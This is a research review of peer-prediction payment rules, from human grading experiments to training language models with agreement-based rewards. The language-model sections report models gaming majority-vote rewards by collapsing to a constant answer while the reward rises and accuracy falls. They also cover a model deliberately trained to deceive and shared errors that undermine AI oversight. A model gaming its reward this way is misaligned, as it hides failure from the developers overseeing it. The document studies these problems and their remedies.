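Baillon and colleagues first tested whether peer betting makes people work for information. They gave 210 American students ten pairs of boxes filled with yellow and blue balls and asked which box in each pair a virtual coin toss had selected. Students could draw one ball from the selected box, but only after counting the zeros in a grid of digits. One group received a flat fee, a second gained or lost £0.20 for each right or wrong choice, and a third used peer betting.

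Paying for accuracy raised the share of grids that students counted by 23 percentage points over the flat fee. Peer betting raised it by 14 to 16 points, depending on the statistical controls, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Peer betting therefore achieved nearly two thirds of the effect of paying for accuracy, without using the right answers. Students who drew a ball usually chose the box it pointed to, even for a flat fee. As a group, the peer-betting students who skipped the counting chose each box at about the announced expected rate, rather than all choosing the same one, as in the uninformative equilibrium where everyone randomises at that rate.

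The second study asked questions whose answers nobody could check. During two weeks in late 2020, 642 students in Britain said whether they had recently been in each of eight situations that broke official Covid-19 guidance, such as sharing a lift. Students in the peer-betting group bet on whether more or fewer people would admit to each situation than in the previous week. Compared with a flat fee, peer betting raised admissions by about 10 percentage points in the first week and 8 or 9 in the second. Showing students the previous week's figures without any bets had no clear effect.

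An increase in admissions could also be strategic, because anyone who expected the others to bet on "true" had a reason to do the same. But half of the students answered a version that asked whether each situation had happened at least twice, and peer betting made no comparable difference in that version. This counts against the strategic explanation, because students who were only trying to coordinate on "true" would have had the same reason to choose it in both versions.

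### Why the results differ

The trick-or-treat players met the same partners 20 or 30 times, while participants in both peer-betting studies took part once and never saw how the others had answered. Repetition clearly helped players coordinate, as the rise from 8 to 46 per cent shows. It doesn't explain why a third of players in the unequal design claimed M&M's from the first round, before they could have learned anything from their partners. Those players could work out the best plan from the table. Gao, Mao and colleagues propose testing the effect of repetition by giving players new partners every round.

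Visible payments may therefore matter too. Baillon and colleagues note that the psychologists in the 2012 survey and the participants in Frank and colleagues' study never saw how the serum worked. The instructions said only that it rewarded honesty and came from a paper in *Science*. People who don't know the formula can't look for an equilibrium that pays more, so these two studies can't show whether the serum discourages uninformative answers. But transparency alone does not make people collude. Baillon and colleagues explained their payments in full and still got better answers, although their table had no square that paid everyone the maximum for agreeing.

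The number of possible answers is a weaker explanation, because peer betting and the trick-or-treat game both used two and had opposite results. Two answers are still easier to coordinate on than a whole vocabulary. In the ESP game for labelling images, which allowed an almost unlimited number of answers, players didn't converge on a single word. They did favour generic words, which is why the program built by Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic (2008) could so often match them without the image. Having many possible answers seems to have limited the loss of information without preventing it.

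Payments for agreement have more room to improve on a flat fee when information takes effort to get. In the trick-or-treat game, players learned which sweet they had without effort, and they were already so honest under a flat fee that such payments could add almost nothing. In the box experiment, getting the information took work, and many people on a flat fee skipped it. But effort also makes a constant answer more attractive once people have discovered it. None of these experiments combined reading that takes effort, payments that everyone understands and repeated contact between the same people, as a course with weekly peer grading would.

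### The tipping point

The numerical example shows how many graders can stop reporting honestly before the honest ones have a reason to follow. Suppose a share *p* of graders always report 1 and the rest are honest. Under output agreement, the tipping point is *p* = 1/4, as the first section showed. At that share, a grader who saw 2 has only an even chance of matching by reporting 2.

A grader who saw 1 reports 1 in any case. So if more than a quarter of graders always report 1, reporting 1 is everyone's best response whichever signal they saw, and each grader who switches gives the next a stronger reason to switch. Below a quarter, graders who always report 1 earn less than honest ones, so they have a reason to return to honest reporting. For "always 2", the tipping point is 31 per cent.

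Correlated agreement subtracts the rate at which reports match on different essays from the rate at which they match on the same essay. If a grader sees 1 and reports it, the probability of a match is *p* + 0.727(1 − *p*) on the same essay and *p* + 0.55(1 − *p*) on a different essay. The constant reporters add *p* to both probabilities, so the difference is 0.177(1 − *p*). If the grader sees 2 and reports it, the reward is 0.667(1 − *p*) − 0.45(1 − *p*) = 0.217(1 − *p*). Reporting the other signal would earn the negative of these amounts. Honesty is therefore the best response for any share *p* below one, though the reward for it shrinks as *p* grows.

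| Share always reporting 1 | Output agreement: honest | Output agreement: always 1 | Correlated agreement: honest | Correlated agreement: always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.195 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.176 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.146 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.098 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.020 | 0 |

If reading an essay takes effort worth 0.10, the tipping point under output agreement falls from 25 to about 8 per cent. Correlated agreement also gains a tipping point, at just under half, as with Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

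The same calculation helps explain the trick-or-treat results. In the unequal design, the tipping point for "always M&M's" is 21 per cent. In a group of three, one player who stubbornly reports M&M's is half of each partner's peers. If the remaining peer is honest, a player who receives gummy bears expects to earn 0.60 by saying so and 1.04 by claiming M&M's. In the equal design, the tipping point is 15 per cent for gummy bears and 25 per cent for M&M's. Honest groups were therefore easier to pull toward gummy bears, and they did move in that direction.

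In the low-pay design, honesty paid more than three times as much as unanimity but was still fragile. With three honest peers, a player who received gummy bears expected 0.39 from honesty and 0.37 from claiming M&M's. If one of those peers always claimed M&M's, the expected amounts became 0.51 and 0.59, so honesty was no longer best. In the dissent design, a player with one such peer still did better by being honest, but no group settled on honesty there either. That failure probably had more to do with how hard the table was to understand.

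### Reasoning from honesty to a constant answer

Honest people can also reason their way to a constant answer before anyone reports. Waggoner and Chen study players who work out their best response to an honest partner, then the partner's best response to that, and so on. In the three-state example from the first section, the first player can't tell the second state from the third, the second player can't tell the first from the second, and each earns 1 if their answers match.

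| Step in the reasoning | State 1 (probability 0.40) | State 2 (0.35) | State 3 (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Star | Triangle | Triangle |
| First player is honest | Star | Triangle | Triangle |
| Second player's best response | Star | Star | Triangle |
| First player's best response to that | Star | Star | Star |
| Second player's best response to that | Star | Star | Star |

If both had ignored their private information and given the initially more likely answer, "triangle", they would also have been in equilibrium and would have been right more often.

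Waggoner and Chen prove that this can happen under any output agreement rule that asks for the most likely value or the median, as long as there are at least three states. They also show that a chain of small doubts about what the other player knows can lead both players to say "star" every time, even when the answer is "triangle" in all but an arbitrarily small fraction of cases.

The reasoning is more stable when the payer asks for an average. Suppose "star" counts as 1 and "triangle" as 0, each player reports the value they expect, and both lose the square of the difference between their reports. A player's best response is then the average of what the partner might report, so each step of the reasoning averages the reports from the step before.

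| Step in the reasoning | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player is honest | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Second player's best response | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| First player's best response | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Second player's best response | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| First player's best response | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Where the reasoning ends | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Waggoner and Chen prove that with this payment the reasoning always converges to the correct average given what is common knowledge. Here, only the starting probabilities are common knowledge, so both players end up reporting 0.40 in every state. This answer is as uninformative as "star" was, though no longer misleading. The theorem is more useful when players share more knowledge, such as when both can see which of two cities a question about snowfall refers to.

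### Learning from past payments

Few people reason through so many steps, but many repeat strategies that have paid well. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) analyses two agents who report on a long series of tasks, each with two possible signals. Before each task, an agent chooses one of four strategies: reporting honestly, swapping the signals, always reporting 1 or always reporting 0. Payment follows a running version of correlated agreement, in which an agent gains 1 if its current report matches the partner's report on the same task and loses 1 if it matches the partner's report on the previous task.

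Learning rules are commonly required to have no regret, meaning that in the long run the agent earns on average at least as much as any single fixed strategy would have earned against the same partner. Feng and colleagues prove that this requirement is not enough to guarantee honesty under any mechanism of this type. Under correlated agreement, for example, if the partner always reports 1, the partner's current and previous reports are the same, so every strategy earns zero. Two agents who always report 1 therefore have no regret and may continue forever.

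Agents do learn to report honestly when they choose among the four strategies based only on each one's accumulated payment. Their learning rule must treat the strategies alike, give higher probability to those with higher totals, and almost always select a strategy once its total is far enough ahead. Versions of two standard algorithms meet these conditions: multiplicative weights, which makes a strategy's probability grow exponentially with its total, and follow the perturbed leader, which adds random noise to the totals and picks the highest.

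These learners stop giving constant answers because the total reward from such answers stays small. Always reporting 1 earns 1 when the partner moves from 0 to 1, loses 1 when the partner moves back, and otherwise earns nothing. Gains and losses alternate, so the total stays between −1 and 1. With the probabilities from the numerical example, an honest agent with an honest partner gains 0.195 per task on average, or about 20 after 100 tasks. The totals for honesty and swapping always add up to zero, so at any point at least one of them is zero or higher, and the agent keeps trying that strategy. If one agent is honest while the other swaps, both lose until one of them changes. If both happen to use the same strategy for long enough, each agent's choice reinforces the other's.

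Feng and colleagues prove that the two learners end up either both honest or both swapping. Since both outcomes pay the same and the learners begin without a preference, swapping should be about as likely as honesty. In a larger group divided into pairs, some pairs may end up honest and others swapping. Unlike these learners, many people start out honest, as the control group in the trick-or-treat game did.

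The original theorem was missing a condition, which Feng and colleagues added in a later revision. The probability that an agent chooses anything but the leading strategy must fall quickly enough as that strategy's lead grows. Otherwise the agents become ever more likely to use the same informative strategy, but they may never entirely stop departing from it. In the revision, Feng and colleagues also withdrew the paper's simulations as support, because the code drew signals that violated the theorem's correlation assumption and counted pairs that settled on a constant answer as having converged.

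The result covers only two signals. It assumes that reading takes no effort and that agents find out after each task what all four strategies would have earned. The four strategies don't include marking by a feature such as an essay's length.

### Standards that drift

Graders can move from honesty to a constant answer gradually, as their threshold for a "high" mark shifts a little at a time. In the model of Frongillo and colleagues from the first section, each grader's impression is a number made up of a shared part and an individual part of equal variance, and graders write "high" when that number is above some threshold. Frongillo and colleagues also calculate how the threshold moves if a few graders at a time adopt their best response to the current one.

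Half of what makes an impression unusual is individual to the grader, so a grader whose impression is *x* expects the peer's to be *x*/2. Under output agreement, "high" is the better report only if the peer is more likely than not to be above the line, which requires *x* to be at least twice the line. If the line is at 0.1, the best response is a line at 0.2. If the line moves 5 per cent of the way to the best response in each round of grading, it grows by 5 per cent per round. The share of essays marked "high" then falls from 47 per cent at the start to less than 2 per cent after 70 rounds. A line that starts below zero moves down until nearly every essay is marked "high".

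Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule reverses the drift. A grader now writes "high" if the peer is more likely than usual to do so. If the peer draws the line at 0.1, the grader's best response is to draw it at about 0.03, so the line moves back toward zero. Constant answers are still equilibria, but any small departure from them grows until the graders are using an informative standard. In this model, the robust Bayesian truth serum and the determinant mechanism lead to the same line. In an earlier study by Shnayder and colleagues, agents gradually switched to whichever fixed strategy was paying better. Informative equilibria were also more robust there under multi-task rules than under output agreement.

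However, the payer can't choose the standard. With the line at zero, exactly half of the essays are "high". If a teacher announces a line that 90 per cent of essays should pass, the line will drift until only half pass.

Under output agreement, a line between two groups of essays can still hold if the groups are clearly separate and graders perceive the difference well, because few impressions then fall close enough to the line to start the drift. This case is close to the original two-signal model. With three clearly separate groups, a line can hold in either gap under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, so the payer can choose between two standards.

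A payer who can't count on such gaps can use a finer grading scale than necessary. Frongillo and colleagues propose collecting grades on a four-level scale under correlated agreement, giving credit for grades that are the same or adjacent, and converting them to "high" and "low" afterwards. In their model, the three boundaries between the grades settle at about −0.73, 0 and 0.73. The teacher can pass roughly 70, 50 or 30 per cent of the essays by choosing which grades count as "high".

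## What happens when language models are rewarded for agreeing?

Developers can train a language model without correct answers by rewarding it for agreeing with itself. Accuracy usually rises at first, sometimes almost as far as it would with correct answers. In longer runs, many models end up giving the same answer to every question, like graders who write "good" on every essay.

### The majority-vote reward as output agreement

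In reinforcement learning, a model answers questions, a rule scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more likely. The rule usually compares each answer with a known correct one, but a majority-vote reward doesn't require one. Instead, the model answers the same question many times, with some randomness, and each sample earns 1 if its final answer is the most common one and 0 otherwise.

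*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded version, in which each sample's reward is the share of samples with the same answer. This is output agreement on a different scale, because with *n* samples the share equals 1/*n* plus (*n* − 1)/*n* times the average payment from comparing the sample with each of the others. The majority-vote reward differs only in comparing each sample with the group's most common answer.

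Suppose a model marks the earlier mix of strong and weak essays as honest graders would. Each sampled grade is then 1 with probability 0.862 for a strong essay and 0.238 for a weak one. The table assumes many samples.

| What the model does | Graded reward | Majority-vote reward | Information about quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks as it did before training | 0.70 | 0.81 | Some |
| Always gives an essay its most common mark | 1.00 | 1.00 | Separates strong from weak |
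| Always answers 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | None |

Always answering 1 earns the maximum, as it does under output agreement. But the human graders could not do what the second row describes, because each had a single impression of an essay and couldn't tell whether the peer's was the same. A model can learn to give the same essay the same mark every time. Any model that answers every question consistently in this way earns the maximum, whether its answers are all correct, all wrong or all 1.

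### Where the analogy breaks down

Human graders need a plan or a shared habit to settle on a constant answer. A language model's samples all come from the same parameters, so a change that makes "1" more likely affects every sample at once, without any communication. In an equilibrium, no single grader can gain by changing strategy alone. This test has no counterpart for the samples, because one sample can't change strategy without the others.

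A model usually starts with informative answers because it has already learned from a large body of text. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, maximising the majority-vote reward drives the probability of the initially most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. With two possible answers, the tipping point is one half. In the example, strong essays start above it and weak essays below it, so training on each essay separately would lead to the second row of the table, not the third.

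Training doesn't treat questions separately, though, because the same parameters produce all the answers. The algorithm raises the reward in small steps from the model's current state, and doesn't compare distant strategies as a reasoning player might. A constant answer earns no more reward than consistent, informative ones, so whether a model learns to give one depends on which of the two is easier to reach.

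### Runs in which accuracy improved

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on the questions from the same tests they used to evaluate them, but without the answers. For each question, they took the most common answer among 64 samples as the label, then used 32 of the samples for training. They trained for 10 to 80 episodes, depending on the test. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. The scores are the percentage of individual answers that were correct.

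| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before | After | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9 | 40.2 | 4.6 | 10.0 |
| AMC | 35.6 | 68.1 | 23.3 | 32.3 |
| MATH-500 | 46.7 | 83.4 | 48.6 | 63.7 |
| GPQA | 29.1 | 27.7 | 30.8 | 34.1 |

The models did more than learn to repeat their original majority answers. After Zuo and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, its single answers were over 20 points more accurate than its majority votes had been before training. Training on one test also raised scores on the others.

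Zuo and colleagues attribute part of this success to "lucky hits". On AIME 2024, the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was initially right for only 37 per cent of questions, yet 92 per cent of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6 per cent of all answers. Even when the majority answer was wrong, most wrong answers differed from it and correctly earned nothing. The 92 per cent somewhat overstates the quality of the rewards, because on the other 63 per cent of questions only wrong answers earned a reward. Lucky hits are also rarer when a model's answers are more similar.

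Gains were smaller on harder questions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy rose from 25.9 to 71.2 per cent on the easiest of the five levels of MATH-500, but only from 22.3 to 39.2 per cent on the hardest. Qwen models can improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness, so their large gains may not come entirely from rewarding agreement.

### Runs that collapsed

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of reward for longer and on larger sets of questions. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 16 questions 32 times each. When the questions came from MATH or past AIME papers, accuracy on other tests rose about as much as it did when the model was trained with correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of the final accuracy from training with correct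 answers, then fell sharply. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every question with "1" surrounded by incoherent text.

The reward jumped just as accuracy fell, so a developer watching only the reward would have thought training was going well. The larger Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO, and training on MATH for more than two passes through the questions also ended in collapse. Ye and colleagues saw the same pattern in several models. Accuracy often rose early in training and then fell sharply. As it fell, the final answers became less varied, until a model gave the same answer to whole batches of questions.

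In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the constant answer was "0". In the paper's example, the model worked through the problem correctly and then wrote "0" as its final answer. Ye and colleagues argue that changing the last few words is the easiest way to raise agreement. Collapse is common across models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), every model failed under prolonged training with a reward for confidence, and all but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also failed with majority votes.

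Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 alone. The model's samples came to agree on a single answer for nearly every question, but that answer varied from question to question, and accuracy stayed high. They suggest that with so few questions, the model soon agrees with itself on each of them and the reward stops changing it. In a larger set, there are still questions on which the samples disagree, and giving the same answer to every question makes them agree on all of these at once.

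A small set protects a model only if the model's majority answers are already good. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the more general point that training a model on its own answers depends critically on how reliable those answers are as labels.

### Why many wrong votes do little harm

Training on majority votes can help even when the votes are often wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at whole batches of questions. Each training step combines the parameter changes from all the questions in a batch. In typical batches, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's answer to it. A single wrong label therefore matters little, but wrong labels do harm when many of them push the parameters in the same direction.

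Wilson and colleagues compared the direction of a training step under different rewards with its direction when correct answers were rewarded. They measured similarity with a cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and negative for opposing ones. After a correction for the noise in finite batches, the majority-vote reward had a cosine of 1, within the margin of error, on all five models.

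They then took correct rewards and reversed some of them. In one condition they chose the rewards to reverse at random, and in the other they reversed those of the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. The figures are for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

| Rewards reversed | Cosine, reversed at random | Cosine, reversed by length |
|---|---|---|
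| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Mistakes that follow a common rule add up instead of cancelling out as random mistakes do. The rule here involves length, which human graders could also use as a low-effort signal. A slight general tendency to answer "1" would not cancel out either, because it is the same mistake on every question.

Even when each training step moves the model in the right direction, training on majority votes works less well than training on correct answers. After 20 steps of training on majority votes, Qwen3-4B-Base's single-sample accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 26.2 points after training on correct answers. The accuracy of its majority answer over 64 samples rose only from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent, whereas training on correct answers raised it to 84.5 per cent. Most of the single-sample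 gain from majority votes therefore came from the model giving its existing majority answer more reliably. Training on votes also corrected some majority answers. Of the 66 problems at the hardest level that had a wrong majority answer at the start, 13 had a correct one by the end, about three times as many as chance variation would produce.

These runs were too short to provide much evidence about collapse, which took hundreds of steps in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment. Over the nine steps Wilson and colleagues tracked, the errors already built up slightly faster than purely random errors would.

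### Preventing the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 per cent of the DAPO problems, with their correct answers, and used them to find the point where accuracy peaked. Accuracy on the other tests was close to its best at the same point. This method requires some verified answers, but far fewer than ordinary training does.

Another remedy is to take the votes once, from the original model, and keep those labels throughout training. Unlike early stopping, this removes the incentive to always give the same answer. If the fixed labels in the essay example are 1 for strong essays and 2 for weak ones, always answering 1 earns 0.50, while giving each essay its own label earns 1.00. On mathematics problems, where few answers are "1", always answering 1 would earn almost nothing. Shafayat and colleagues found that training with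 fixed labels was much more stable than training with votes that change with the model, and about as effective.

Wilson and colleagues found less favourable results for fixed labels. Labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but produced far less of the change that correct answers would. Wilson and colleagues measured training steps on one model, while Shafayat and colleagues measured final accuracy on another, so both results may be right. Fixed labels also can't improve as the model does.

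Shafayat and colleagues also trained a model on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems. Developers can identify these problems without correct answers by measuring how strongly the votes agree. The model didn't collapse in three passes through them, and it was about as accurate as a model trained on the whole set with correct answers. Its reward soon settled near 0.9, so it had little to gain from giving the same answer to every problem. The researchers acknowledge that longer training could still cause a collapse.

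*Co-rewarding* rephrases the questions and rewards the model for giving the same answer across different wordings. Ye and colleagues keep the reward for agreement but leave the final answer out of the training step, so that only the reasoning before it changes directly. Both methods still reward a constant answer, since a model that always answers "1" agrees with itself however the question is worded. But they make that answer harder to reach, and in the published runs this was enough to keep training stable.

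Ye and colleagues compared the methods on nine tests of mathematics, coding, instruction following and general knowledge. For methods that collapsed, they used the best version of the model from before the collapse, so the majority-vote scores already benefit from stopping training in time.

| Average score (%) | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.96 | 28.01 | 29.48 |
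| Majority vote, stopped in time | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Rephrased questions | 34.74 | 30.48 | 41.25 |
| Final answer left out of the training step | 35.19 | 31.21 | 43.25 |
| Correct answers | 35.55 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

Rephrasing helped one model and made almost no difference to the other two. Leaving out the final answer improved results by 0.3 to 2.6 points over stopping in time and came close to training with correct answers. A developer with a few verified answers can therefore get most of the benefit on these models by stopping in time.

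Other remedies change which votes count. A common training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts a group's average reward from each sample's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a share *f* of the samples gave the most common answer, each of them gets a weight of √((1 − *f*)/*f*), which is 1 when half of them agree and 3 when only a tenth do. Each of these samples therefore affects training more when fewer samples agree. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) withholds the positive reward unless one answer is clearly ahead. This guards against weak majorities early in training, but it doesn't withhold the reward from a model that always answers "1", because all of its samples agree.

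Developers can also bring in outside information, as a payer does with spot checks. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes checking the votes with an external tool, so that a popular wrong answer doesn't gain votes from round to round. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), supplying correct labels for some questions substantially reduced collapse. But the researchers chose those questions only from ones where they already knew the vote was wrong. A developer without correct answers couldn't do this, so the experiment probably overstates how much a limited number of labels would help.

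### Internal coherence maximization

A model can also produce labels that agree across different questions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this called internal coherence maximization. It searches for labels, such as "true" or "false" for each claim in a list, that fit together according to a pretrained model, which has learned from text but had no further training. Developers then train the model on those labels.

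The main part of the score is mutual predictability. For each example, the model sees all the other examples with their labels and assigns a probability to this example's label. The score adds up the logarithms of these probabilities:

mutual predictability = Σ log *P*(label *i* | example *i*, all other labelled examples).

The score is high if the labels all follow one concept that the model understands, such as mathematical correctness, because the others then make each label easy to guess. But a single label for everything is also easy to guess. Suppose that with accurate labels the model gives each one a probability of 0.90 on average, which contributes about −0.105 per example. If every label is "true", the model sees nothing but "true" and might give the next one a probability of 0.99, which contributes only −0.010. The constant labelling wins. (Contrast-consistent search, an earlier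 label-free method, has a trivial solution as well, which is to give every statement a probability of one half.)

Wen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to the same question as true, or judging response A better than response B and also B better than A.

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
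3. Where two labels contradict each other, replace them with the consistent pair that scores best.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, keep the change only with some probability, which is lower for larger drops and declines as the search goes on.

How well the penalty works depends on the task. When the task is to compare two responses, it rules out giving every comparison the same label, because reversing the order of the responses must reverse the label. When questions have several proposed answers, it rules out labelling every answer "true" but not labelling every answer "false". This limitation mattered little in practice, because even without the penalty the search rarely ended with one label for everything on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Without the penalty, it almost always did so on Alpaca, a set of response comparisons.

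For comparisons, the penalty is the same if "true" and "false" are swapped throughout a set of labels, but the pretrained model has learned what the words mean and assigns a higher probability to the unswapped labels.

The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models after training on different labels. GSM8K tests whether the model can recognise correct solutions to school mathematics problems. In the last row, the model guesses which of two blog posts a man wrote.

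| Task | Coherence-based labels | Labels from GPT-4o's votes | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 75.1 | 78.1 (correct) |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 81.9 | 92.0 (correct) |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.2 | 65.5 (one human's judgement) |
| Author's gender | 79.7 | 77.0 | 80.5 (correct) |

On the last task, human annotators were right only 60 per cent of the time, so the coherence-based labels were better than theirs. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched a version trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. The scores came from a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus.

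The method can only find concepts that the pretrained model already treats as important. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method's labels were no better than random guesses, because nothing in the task pointed to that preference. The method therefore finds whatever concept best organises the examples for the model, which may not be the one the developer had in mind. Wen and colleagues accept that people still have to check whether the model has interpreted a task as intended.

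*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why coherence can substitute for labels. A set of answers is coherent if a pretrained model assigns it high probability as a whole, which also means that it has a short description relative to the model. Preferring short descriptions helps keep a learner from fitting accidental patterns in small datasets. The argument assumes that the pretrained model approximates the world that produced the data well, and it treats the whole training process as partly supervised. Coherence alone would not be enough, because a set of answers that gives everything the same label also has a very short description.

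### Errors that models share

A developer could try to avoid self-agreement by rewarding a model for agreeing with a different one. This works well if the two models make different mistakes. If they make the same mistakes, those mistakes act like a low-effort signal, because the models can agree on them and they vary from question to question.

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, they rarely give the same wrong answer. In the second row of the table, both are wrong on 15 per cent of questions and choose the same wrong option on two thirds of those.

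| | Both right | Same wrong answer | Reward for matching | Accuracy when they match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 64% | 1.3% | 0.65 | 98% |
| Shared errors | 75% | 10% | 0.85 | 88% |

The models with shared errors earn more than equally accurate models with independent errors, even though their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Subtracting the rate at which answers to different questions match doesn't remove this advantage. If each model uses the four options equally often, that rate is 0.25 in both cases, which leaves a reward of 0.40 for independent errors and 0.60 for shared ones.

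*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to questions that both get wrong. With four options and evenly spread errors, this would happen a third of the time by chance. Counting only these questions keeps two models from looking alike merely because both are accurate. Errors were correlated, and substantially more so between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture. The correlation was also higher between more accurate models. Some of it may come from the questions, since one wrong option can be much more plausible than the others, but shared errors have the same effect on a developer who relies on agreement, whatever their cause.

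*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) states the same practical conclusion in its title. A developer choosing a second model to supply the votes gains some independence by picking one from another company, but may lose some of it by picking a more accurate one.

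## Can peer-prediction scores be used to evaluate and train language models?

A developer who rewards models for agreeing may end up with constant answers or shared mistakes. Peer prediction rewards information instead, but its original form requires the developer to know how signals are distributed. Without that knowledge, the developer can use a language model's probabilities to forecast a peer's report, because a language model assigns a probability to any text, including a page of reasoning.

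### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses such forecasts, rather than correct answers, to evaluate and train models. The models being evaluated are the participants, and a separate model, called the expert, makes the forecasts. The expert may be much weaker than the participants. The method works as follows for each question.

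1. Every participant writes an answer.
2. One participant becomes the source and another the target.
3. The expert gives the probability of the target's exact answer, once without seeing the source's answer and once after reading it.
4. The source earns the increase in the logarithm of that probability:

   score = log *P*(target's answer | source's answer) − log *P*(target's answer).

5. The roles rotate through all pairs, and each participant's score is the total it earned as a source.

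Suppose two models solve a physics problem. The source earns a positive score if its derivation raises the probability the expert assigns to the target's derivation, and a negative score if it lowers it. When the expert's probabilities are correct, the average score is the mutual information between the two answers. Mutual information was also the basis of the payments that made honesty a dominant strategy. The answers are typically several hundred words long, so most of the score comes from predicting the reasoning rather than the conclusion.

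The prompt describes the source and target as two students, Alice and Bob. Before the current question, it shows the expert three earlier questions with both students' answers. The prompt for the forecast without the source shows only Bob's earlier answers. The expert can infer from these examples how Bob tends to write, and the examples also affect the scores of constant answers.

### What the theorems require

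The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts have a common prior. It is then an equilibrium for everyone to be honest, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected payoff. Other equilibria may give the same expected payoffs, as happens when all agents relabel their answers in the same way.

This theorem also treats the experts as players, who earn more for more accurate probabilities. If the participants follow another strategy, the proof requires the experts to know it and interpret the reports accordingly. The experts in the experiments were ready-made models that never received this payment, so the theorem's ranking of equilibria need not hold for them.

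The second theorem does not require a common prior. It assumes instead that each agent's beliefs are drawn from the same population of possible beliefs, with limits on how much they can vary. With enough participants and experts, honesty is approximately an equilibrium, but it is no longer guaranteed to have the highest payoff.

The theorem can require many participants and experts. Suppose there are four possible answers, one participant's answer never changes the probability of another's by a factor of more than 2.7, and any two agents' probabilities for an answer differ by no more than the same factor. The theorem then requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts to guarantee with 95 per cent confidence that nobody gains more than 0.1 nats by lying. The main training experiment had four participants and one expert, so the theorem does not support its results.

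### Retraining a deceptive model

Qiu and colleagues assembled 37,079 questions in 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law, and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then tried to restore that accuracy using peer-prediction scores.

The scores came from four copies of the original model, one of which was instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about sixty times smaller than the participants. The researchers paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and trained the deceptive model on 120,000 pairs, using a method that makes the higher-scoring answer in each pair more likely.

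This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training instead on a judge model's direct ratings of each answer, from 1 to 10, gave worse results, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

Two features of the experiment favoured honesty. Three of the four participants were honest, so an honest answer was usually used to predict another honest answer. The scores also came from a fixed collection of answers, so the model could not get a higher reward by drifting towards a constant answer along with its own copies. That feedback caused the collapses under majority-vote rewards. The experiment is good evidence that a very small expert can pick out better answers from a mostly honest pool, but repeated training on fresh scores could still give a different result.

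### Why a weaker expert can do better

The scores also worked reasonably well for comparing models that had no special training. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, Llama models with 405 billion parameters tended to outscore those with 70 billion, which tended to outscore those with 8 billion. Average scores followed average accuracy much more closely in some subjects than in others.

| Subject | Correlation between score and accuracy |
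|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 0.66 |
| All other subjects | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

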